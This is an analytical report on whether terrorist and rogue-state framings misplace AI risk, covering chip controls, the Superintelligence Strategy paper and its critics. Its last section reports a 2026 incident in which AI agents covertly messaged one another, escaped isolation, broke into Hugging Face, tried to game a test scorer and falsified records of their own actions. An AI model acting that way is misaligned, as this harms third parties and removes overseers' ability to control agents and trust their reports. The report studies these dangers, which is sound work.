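# Do rogue-state and terrorist framings misplace the main sources of AI risk?

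## The rogue-actor framing and the two objections to it

Governments and AI companies often justify controls on advanced artificial intelligence by citing the danger that terrorists or hostile states will get hold of it. The argument borrows from nuclear nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous capability from spreading by controlling materials, knowledge or access. Critics raise two objections. The first is that a catastrophe is more likely to begin with frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), or with the race between the United States and China, than with a terrorist cell. The second is that talk of terrorists and pariah states disguises a different aim, which is to keep rivals and poorer countries behind.

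Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that advanced AI could be "a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists". They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows in proportion to the number of people who have both the skill to make a pathogen and access to the technology, since only one of them needs to act. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect AI assistants to multiply that figure by orders of magnitude.

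A Harvard economist makes the objection in a 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The column starts from an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, which the economist blames on human error and hubris rather than malice. The economist sees Washington and Beijing locked in an arms race that neither will slow, with safety coming second to speed.

Neither text is as one-sided as its most quotable line suggests. The column accepts that rogue states and terrorist groups will sooner or later try to make weapons with open models. Hendrycks and colleagues list malicious use as one of four categories of risk, alongside an AI race, failures inside organisations, and AIs that escape human control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight each danger deserves and which should drive policy.

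### Misuse, accidents and structure

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that people working on AI policy sorted its dangers into two categories. *Misuse* covered people who use AI unethically, most clearly those who act from malice, such as someone who fakes a video of a politician or turns a drone into a bomb. *Accident* covered systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that both categories include only the last step in a causal chain, the person who did the bad thing or the machine that failed. They added a third perspective, *structure*, for risk that comes from the situation actors are in.

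One of their illustrations comes from 1914 and involves no AI. On a reading that historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to spread a war that most of them entered defensively. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. The other illustration is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

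The categories differ in whether, and how, changing one actor would remove most of the danger. If changing one person's motives or access would remove it, the risk is one of misuse. If more care or skill from one engineer would, it is an accident risk. If the danger would stay about the same after any single actor behaved better, the risk is structural. A race between two states is a clear example, because the other state would still be racing if one behaved better.

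Two further terms come from technical work on AI safety. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims its developers did not want it to have. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment need not go that far, because operators may be able to switch a badly behaved model off. Nor does loss of control have to start with a misaligned system: Hendrycks and colleagues describe armies and companies that hand over decisions to machines because their competitors do. (They also use "rogue AIs" for systems that escape control, which invites confusion. A rogue *actor* is a terrorist group or a small pariah state.)

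The 2019 scheme treats misalignment as a kind of accident, since nobody intends the harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it deserves more prominence than that classification gives it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, and they regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon.

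The boundaries between these categories are unclear in ways that matter for this dispute, and negligence is the hardest case to classify. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much of the existential risk, maybe most of it, comes from negligent but unintended events, which neither word describes well. Rohin Shah replies that people do speak of "accidents" while assigning blame, as they did with Boeing over the 737 MAX. Barnett and Scher count harm by incautious actors as misuse, even when it is accidental. Two writers who agree about the risks can therefore rank "misuse" and "accidents" differently because they define the terms differently.

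Suppose a company, under pressure from a competitor, releases a model too early, and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen. The terrorist misused the model, but the developer was careless to release it, and competition contributed to that carelessness. Both sides of the dispute could cite the resulting catastrophe as support for their view.

### Location, attention and motive

The objection that the framing misplaces the risk contains two claims that are easy to confuse. An article on HSToday, a homeland-security news site, claims in one sentence both that problems of control are less prominent in discussions of risk and that they could be at least as dangerous as hostile actors.

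The claim about danger, or location claim, is that most of the expected catastrophic harm (the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its size) comes from frontier developers and racing. The attention claim is that the rogue-actor framing draws money, staff and political effort away from addressing those sources. The charge of bad faith adds a motive claim, that nonproliferation language is a pretext and governments adopted the policy to gain dominance.

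None of these claims entails another. A government that restricts chip exports purely to stay ahead may still reduce risk by keeping chips from a state that would have done harm with them. An official who sincerely fears bioterrorism may spend a whole budget on preventing it while the larger danger grows in a nearby AI laboratory. The location claim can also be true while the attention claim is false, because some measures address both dangers. For example, Barnett and Scher want governments to build the capacity to monitor and halt AI development, chiefly to prevent loss of control, and they expect the same capacity to reduce the risk of terrorism.

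The attention claim could be true and harmless if rogue actors did account for most of the danger, since effort would then be going to the right place. But the critics need only show that an extra dollar or inspector would do more good on risks from developers than where it goes now. That could be true even if developers accounted for, say, a third of the harm, if almost nobody were working on it.

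Barnett and Scher rate a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establish sole control of it, as low on misuse but high on loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate light regulation of private companies, which is roughly the present arrangement, as high on both misuse and loss of control and moderate on war. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, so they carry little weight as measurements. Still, they describe a coherent possibility, in which a policy succeeds at nonproliferation but leaves the other dangers unchanged or makes them worse.

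Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so anyone arguing about where the main risk lies has to extrapolate from failures at AI developers, records of what hostile groups have done with AI, expert estimates, and tests of *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Large measured uplift for novices, together with a good record of control at the laboratories, would be strong evidence against the claim that the rogue-actor framing misplaces the main sources of risk.

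Attention seems easier to measure because budgets, mandates and testing programmes are documented, but these records don't show where attention would have gone without the rogue-actor framing. A legislator who funds an AI testing institute out of fear of bioweapons might otherwise have funded work on misalignment, or nothing.

The best evidence of motive would be what officials wrote and said when they designed a policy. Without that, one can check how well the policy fits its stated purpose. Signs of a poor fit include that it binds countries nobody suspects of helping terrorists, that it leaves open the route a terrorist would most likely take, or that officials relax it in exchange for money or a trade concession. A poor fit is consistent with pretext, but also with haste or a compromise between agencies, and many people usually shape a large policy, for more than one reason.

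### Terrorists, embargoed states and China

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "rogue actor" in a sense that excludes China, but American chip rules cover a wider group. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, describes them in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* as covering China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under arms embargoes. *AI chip smuggling into China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria alongside China. The same controls thus apply to countries with very different capabilities, so an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

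Terrorist groups do not train frontier models, so the danger they pose through AI depends on how much a model built by someone else helps them do harm. They might get access through an ordinary account, by theft, or by downloading an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Limits on bulk chip exports do little to prevent any of these. An embargoed state, such as Iran, North Korea or Russia, has ministries, intelligence services and engineers, and can put a model to military or criminal use on a scale no terrorist cell can match, but it lacks the hardware and talent to build the best models itself.

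China trains advanced models, makes some of its own chips and supplies models to others. Because it is also one of the two competitors in the great-power race, classing it as a "rogue state" treats a structural risk as a misuse risk. The remedy then changes from an agreement between competitors to denying one of them the technology. The Business Standard column calls for international cooperation modelled on Cold War arms control, which makes sense with Beijing but not with a terrorist cell.

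Figures for computing power give a rough idea of who could train a frontier model. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American lead is still widening. A 2026 explainer from the Indian news site ABP Live uses Epoch's data to put the US share of capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026 at about 78%. India, which is under no embargo, has 1.6% of the total.

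An older Epoch AI count, for May 2025, put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. That count used a list of known computing clusters, while the newer one uses customs and production data, so the difference between them is poor evidence that China's share has fallen.

The Chinese figure is the uncertain one. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data on China as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip) were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or some 12% of the 17.1 million worldwide reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index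 Report 2026*. This share is close to the estimate from customs data.

Another gap is that Chinese customers rent chips located abroad through the cloud. US rules generally permit this, and Epoch AI leaves it out of the smuggling estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes more generally that a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its geography. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This gives some support to the location claim for dangers that arise only at the frontier, because few organisations can create them. It is irrelevant to the danger from a terrorist with a downloaded model, who does not need a data centre.

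A comparable percentage for the embargoed states is hard to find, but the evidence suggests it is very small. Russia is the best documented case. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, which appears in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russian imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of the remaining imports, up from about 22% in 2021. Miller, in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*, reports that Russia has smuggled in thousands of chips for its drones but still calls the country a bit player. Thousands of chips can matter a good deal on a battlefield, but they are a tiny fraction of the world stock of 17.1 million.

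Sanctions explain only part of this. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts much of the blame on weak property rights and unaccountable elites. He describes a similar pattern in Iran, where a technology boom in the 2010s ended after members of the elite expropriated the successful companies.

Russian firms still use AI, much of it developed abroad. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text processed on its cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026. Chinese models handled much of the rest, with 21.2% going to Alibaba's Qwen and 13.5% to DeepSeek. Another 7.5% went to GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that Russian customers can run regardless of US chip policy.

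## The 2025 Superintelligence Strategy paper and its critics

The narrow sense of "rogue actor" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper makes one of the most detailed cases for AI nonproliferation, so it is a fair place to test the objection that the rogue-actor framing misplaces the danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

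### Three threats and three responses

Hendrycks and colleagues see three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors, and AI systems that escape human control. Rival states may race for a "superweapon", such as a means of finding every hidden nuclear submarine, which would wreck nuclear deterrence. Rogue actors might use AI to design a pathogen or to attack power grids and water plants, which today takes rare skill or a government's resources. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, as a group willing to do such things.

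"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three routes to a loss of control that happen to match the older categories of structure, misuse and accident. Companies and armies may hand over so many decisions that switching the machines off would do too much harm. Someone may release a dangerous system on purpose. Or automated AI research may advance faster than its safeguards.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterring rival states through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that if one state tries to monopolise advanced AI, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, because that state could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everybody. Sabotage could start with spying and corrupted training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile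 strikes on data centres. The paper proposes nonproliferation as the response to rogue actors. Its third proposal, competitiveness, includes domestic chip factories, drones, and legal duties for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Toward its end, *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs six specific threats with responses. The right-hand column of the table below, added for this report, classifies each threat as a misuse, accident or structural risk.

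| Threat | Response that Hendrycks and colleagues propose | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation | Misuse |
| Deliberate release of a dangerous AI agent | Nonproliferation | Misuse that leads to loss of control |
| Loss of control in automated AI research | Deterrence | Accident, made likelier by racing |
| Superweapons | Deterrence | Structural |
| Gradual handover of decisions to AI | Competitiveness (forecasting tools, duties of loyalty for AI agents) | Structural |
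| Shift in the basis of economic power | Competitiveness (domestic chip factories) | Structural |

Nonproliferation addresses two of the six. *Superintelligence Strategy* even says that deterrence is its main idea and that readers in a hurry could skip the chapters on the other two responses.

### How likely a loss of control is

Hendrycks and colleagues give their strongest warning about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. If one system could do world-class research at 100 times a human's pace, its owner could make 10,000 copies. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. People could not check the work at that speed without slowing it greatly. They also could not rehearse the later stages, since a failed rehearsal might itself be the disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues write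 that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a "full-throttle" recursion with today's best safeguards, and they attach no comparable likelihood to a terrorist attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also compares how much risk different generations would accept. In its account, which cites no source, Robert Oppenheimer asked his fellow physicist Arthur Compton before the first atomic test what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be tolerable. Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind; a 10% chance would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

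Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep risk near Compton's figure, but it is unclear how anyone could show that an AI project's risk is that low. Physicists could calculate from theory whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, whereas AI research, by the paper's own description, often advances through "atheoretical tinkering".

This makes it hard to accuse the paper of treating terrorists as the main danger. But it doesn't quite show that the paper ranks loss of control above terrorism, because "highly likely" applies only if somebody attempts a full-throttle recursion, and comparing the two risks also requires the chance of an attempt. To take invented figures, if there were a one-in-twenty chance of an attempt and a four-in-five chance that an attempt would end in loss of control, the overall chance of losing control this way would be 4%. The authors expect the threat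 of sabotage to keep attempts rare, so their estimate of the overall danger depends heavily on whether deterrence works.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that MAIM works by default. He argues that states have seldom struck first even where it would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea got its bomb by gambling correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. If he is right, attempts to gain AI dominance are more likely than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, and more of the danger lies with frontier projects.

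Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that corporations as well as nations face pressure to risk losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly discuss this pressure as a problem between states, though for now it is companies that would carry out a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come closer to Mowshowitz's point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the deterrence scheme. They say that most frontier developers are planning for a recursion, and that if a state undertook one, even its allies would have good reason to worry. A friendly government that lost control of a superintelligence would be as dangerous as a hostile one, so on this view the activity matters more than who undertakes it.

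Several critics warned that threats of sabotage could lead to war through bad intelligence or a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist even without a doctrine of deterrence. Opponents of the rogue-actor framing make, in effect, the same structural argument.

The binding domestic duties that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for developers mostly concern misuse, even though they think the worst danger lies elsewhere. They would have governments test models before release, but the tests they describe measure whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon or get past a company's safeguards. Their liability rule would hold developers partly responsible when somebody maliciously uses a model to do great harm. For the recursion, they list precautions that a project "could consider": limits on the system's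 hacking skills, isolation from outside networks, monitoring, and human review. They call such a project ill-advised at present, but none of the laws they propose would forbid it. The pressure to hold back would come from foreign governments that threaten sabotage.

### Tracking chips, securing weights and safeguarding models

Superintelligence Strategy treats rogue actors separately from superpowers because they are harder to deter. A threat to destroy data centres can restrain a superpower, but a terrorist cell has none to lose and may not mind losing its own members. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments have to limit the capabilities of groups whose intentions they cannot restrain. The argument is strong for terrorists but weaker for pariah states, which the paper puts in the same category on the ground that rogue actors are less predictable. North Korea, for example, has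 territory, a government and military assets that others can threaten.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three layers of control. The first, *compute security*, means treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would use visits to data centres and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. New firmware could estimate a chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and could shut the chip down if it was in the wrong country.

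*Information security* protects a model's weights, its trained parameters. A thief who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The recommended measures are mostly ordinary, such as vetting staff and limiting access to those who need it. The authors aim to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak weights on principle, but they consider it implausible to keep out the best state intelligence services. Trying to do so would take years and drive away foreign talent. They say that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also want an international agreement against the open release of models with an expert virologist's abilities, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

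*AI security* covers models that the public uses through a company's service. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity relates to weapons. Identity checks would let a verified virologist ask questions that an anonymous account could not. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Zvi remains unconvinced that such safeguards work in practice.

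In its chapter on rogue actors, *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a hypothetical facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. The example fits poorly, because China is not a rogue actor by the paper's own definition. The choice may simply reflect the scale of smuggling into China, which Epoch AI estimates at hundreds of thousands of chips.

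The chapter on competitiveness suggests a less innocent motive for restricting chip exports. Its summary diagram lists export controls, next to domestic manufacturing, as a way for a country to guarantee its own access to chips. "Superintelligence Strategy" ends its passage on chip factories by promising a "restrictive" chip strategy, then turns to visas for AI scientists. Its introduction expresses the hope of keeping "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

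Elsewhere, "Superintelligence Strategy" treats China as a partner. Its authors want Beijing to track its own chips because neither power gains if terrorists get them, the same reason Washington helped Russia secure its loose nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They accept that a rival superpower may steal American model weights and think public release could be far worse. They also reject the idea that one state should seek a monopoly on capable AI. These positions would be strange if their real purpose were to hold China back. The text supports a charge of muddle better than a charge of pretext, because the same chip controls serve two purposes that the authors do not always distinguish.

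Hendrycks and colleagues argue that limits on computing power sharply constrain rogue actors, because the computing power used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its scores on standard tests. But that correlation concerns what a developer can build, and terrorists would use a model that somebody else had trained.

### Toner on falling costs

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a general argument from this difficulty. She largely agrees that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that enough people would try them, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she disputes the conclusion that only strict, lasting nonproliferation can manage the danger.

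Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of target. A *frontier target* is whatever systems are the most capable at a given time. Such systems cost more to train each year, so few organisations can build them, and the necessary data centres are hard to hide. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Once a developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

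A terrorist needs only a model that reaches a fixed level of capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

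Scholars often object to nuclear comparisons because AI has many ordinary uses and is hard to detect. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Toner's discussion of uranium is a good example.

Her distinction also affects how to judge the chip measures. She writes that export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight AI chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of organisations that can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips and train a frontier model. She is similarly pessimistic about location-reporting firmware as a defence against terrorists but thinks it might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. If she is right, compute security is better suited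 to addressing the dangers of frontier development and racing than the danger Hendrycks and colleagues want it to address.

Toner proposes using the time between when a dangerous AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available, rather than trying to deny access permanently. She calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. During it, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping power and water companies overhaul their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as a sketch. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, as does earlier warning, which is one reason she values trials of how much a model helps people towards a bioweapon. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

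Toner takes Hendrycks and colleagues to mean that access must stay closed indefinitely. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* is less absolute. An appendix of questions and answers describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent defense against malicious use" and says it gives policymakers time to strengthen society's resilience. The two sides are therefore closer than the title of Toner's essay implies. They still differ in emphasis, and that matters for spending. The paper explains in great detail how to gain time but says little about how to use it.

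### Misuse as a fig leaf

Toner also suspects that some people who argue for nonproliferation cite misuse as a "fig leaf" for their real concerns. When she presses them, she often finds that they worry at least as much about AI takeover and expect progress to be so fast that controls would matter only briefly. She suspects they find the fear of takeover too "wacky" to lead with, while stopping hackers and bioterrorists sounds respectable. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues, however, mean what they wrote.

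This differs from the charge that nonproliferation hides a bid for dominance, because the hidden motive here is fear of the systems that frontier developers build. If Toner is right, some of the effort that the rogue-actor framing attracts is deliberately directed at loss of control, which weakens the claim that the framing draws attention away from that risk. She thinks the habit harms credibility and policy design, because people who hear only the public argument think they are being asked to accept permanent and intrusive controls. Her evidence comes from her own conversations, so it is unclear how common the habit is.

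Many people who fear AI takeover use the language of nonproliferation. Barnett and Scher call for limits on the spread of advanced AI in an agenda whose title is about extinction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists not training dangerous models at all as one way to prevent proliferation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies the term to systems that could automate AI research. It suggests, for example, that a treaty might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Such rules would bind frontier developers directly, and the argument for them doesn't depend on the threat of terrorism.

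Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. This is probably their best answer to the complaint that a focus on rogue actors neglects loss of control. They mention ChaosGPT, an agent whose user instructed it to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a much stronger system could copy itself across scattered data centres and fund itself by theft, as North Korea has done with cryptocurrency. In this scenario, keeping weights away from malicious individuals also protects against uncontrolled AI.

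The argument is sound but incomplete. Such a person needs a system that a developer has built and then released or failed to protect, so the developer's decisions still come first. Falling costs are also a problem, because on Toner's reasoning any fixed capability becomes cheaper over time, including the ability to survive and spread unaided. Restricting access would delay the release of such an agent but not rule it out. Toner leaves takeover outside her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Neither position therefore deals adequately with a deliberate release, since nonproliferation cannot prevent it for long and people may not be able to adapt once it has happened.

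### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists with ties to Princeton, reject nonproliferation more thoroughly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it can't be enforced, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and a state can easily afford to build them. They also think it makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply everybody's models, one flaw can affect every product built on the same model, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if model weights leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would be poorly prepared because it had neglected its other defences.

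Narayanan and Kapoor are equally doubtful about safeguards inside the model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a scammer's, because the harmful purpose exists only in the scammer's wider plan. They would rather put defenses where attacks occur, with spam filters, safer browsers, and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. The email example supports their argument better for fraud than for pathogens, because a request about pathogens can reveal its purpose.

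Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues here is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor point to software security, where defenders use the same automated tools as attackers to find flaws and fix them first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that power and water systems can go years without repairs, and that many viruses still have no cure. Each side is persuasive about its own examples, and a policy that suits software may not suit pathogens.

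In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that nonproliferation can provide a few months' delay at most, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. They allow that giving defenders early access during those months could help. But they worry that a government determined to enforce nonproliferation would need ever stronger powers over what people may publish, as when American officials tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

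They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which are difficult to secure in Washington. A president can act alone to restrict a handful of AI companies, and it is "morally satisfying" to put the burden on the firms that create the risk. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) similarly complain in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear framework raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Both complaints are versions of the attention claim, but they concern the neglect of hospital networks and sector rules, not of misaligned AI.

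Narayanan and Kapoor offer little support to anyone who wants to shift the blame from terrorists to frontier developers. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, and worry more about inequality, the concentration of power and the decline of a free press. They accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and that the open models they favour could unleash one. They base their policy on the belief that AI will spread slowly through society and stay under human control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that AI will spread slowly.

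They call a risk "speculative" if its true size might be zero and more observation could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They expect companies to catch a badly behaved system in minor tasks long before trusting it with important ones. Observation can test that expectation too, through the record of what AI systems have done inside the companies that build them.

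## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and other developer incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch misbehaving AI early, and OpenAI had several chances to do so in 2026. Between May and July, without orders from any hostile state or terrorist group, agents in its research systems exchanged unauthorized messages, reached the internet, and finally broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

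### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in ordinary training, before any hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that needed a file it could not reach left the first message on 12 May, asking for the file in an internal service that agents used to install software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to get onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around that time, but the people who later led the security response did not understand its importance.

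On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that agents were using the software service to communicate. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage of the service. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights, took the service offline and fixed the security flaws they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

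This record only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation. The misbehaviour appeared early, mostly in a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But people noticed it twice and let the work continue, so early detection gave little protection.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July the agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to the public, took part with reduced safeguards.

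Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an "attacker" who might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The company also informed law enforcement. On the evidence available that week, the break-in looked like misuse.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

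Safeguards against misuse hindered Hugging Face's response. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the investigators. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The incident does support the identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

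The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The agents did not tamper with the models that the public downloads. But they did collect credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, which a saboteur could have used to do much more damage.

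### METR's reading of the motive

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report.

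OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Most apparently never found the message board, but about 1,200 used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, more than half of those on the board but a small share of all those launched.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both thought at first that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers without doing the hacking, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect the scorer to check how they had got each answer. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would help them fool it. (Words like "wanted" and "hoped"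 are shorthand here for patterns in the agents' actions and in the reasoning text that a model produces as it works.)

OpenAI's version of the test never included that check. The agents could have passed by submitting their answers days earlier, so the attack gained them nothing.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

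The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. METR found that of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, partly from a general tendency to help their "peers". A few refused. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. In every case METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people.

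The review had limits, most of which METR discloses. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. The reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they call those agents "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that, while editing, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers. The review excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which matters for judging the risk of catastrophe.

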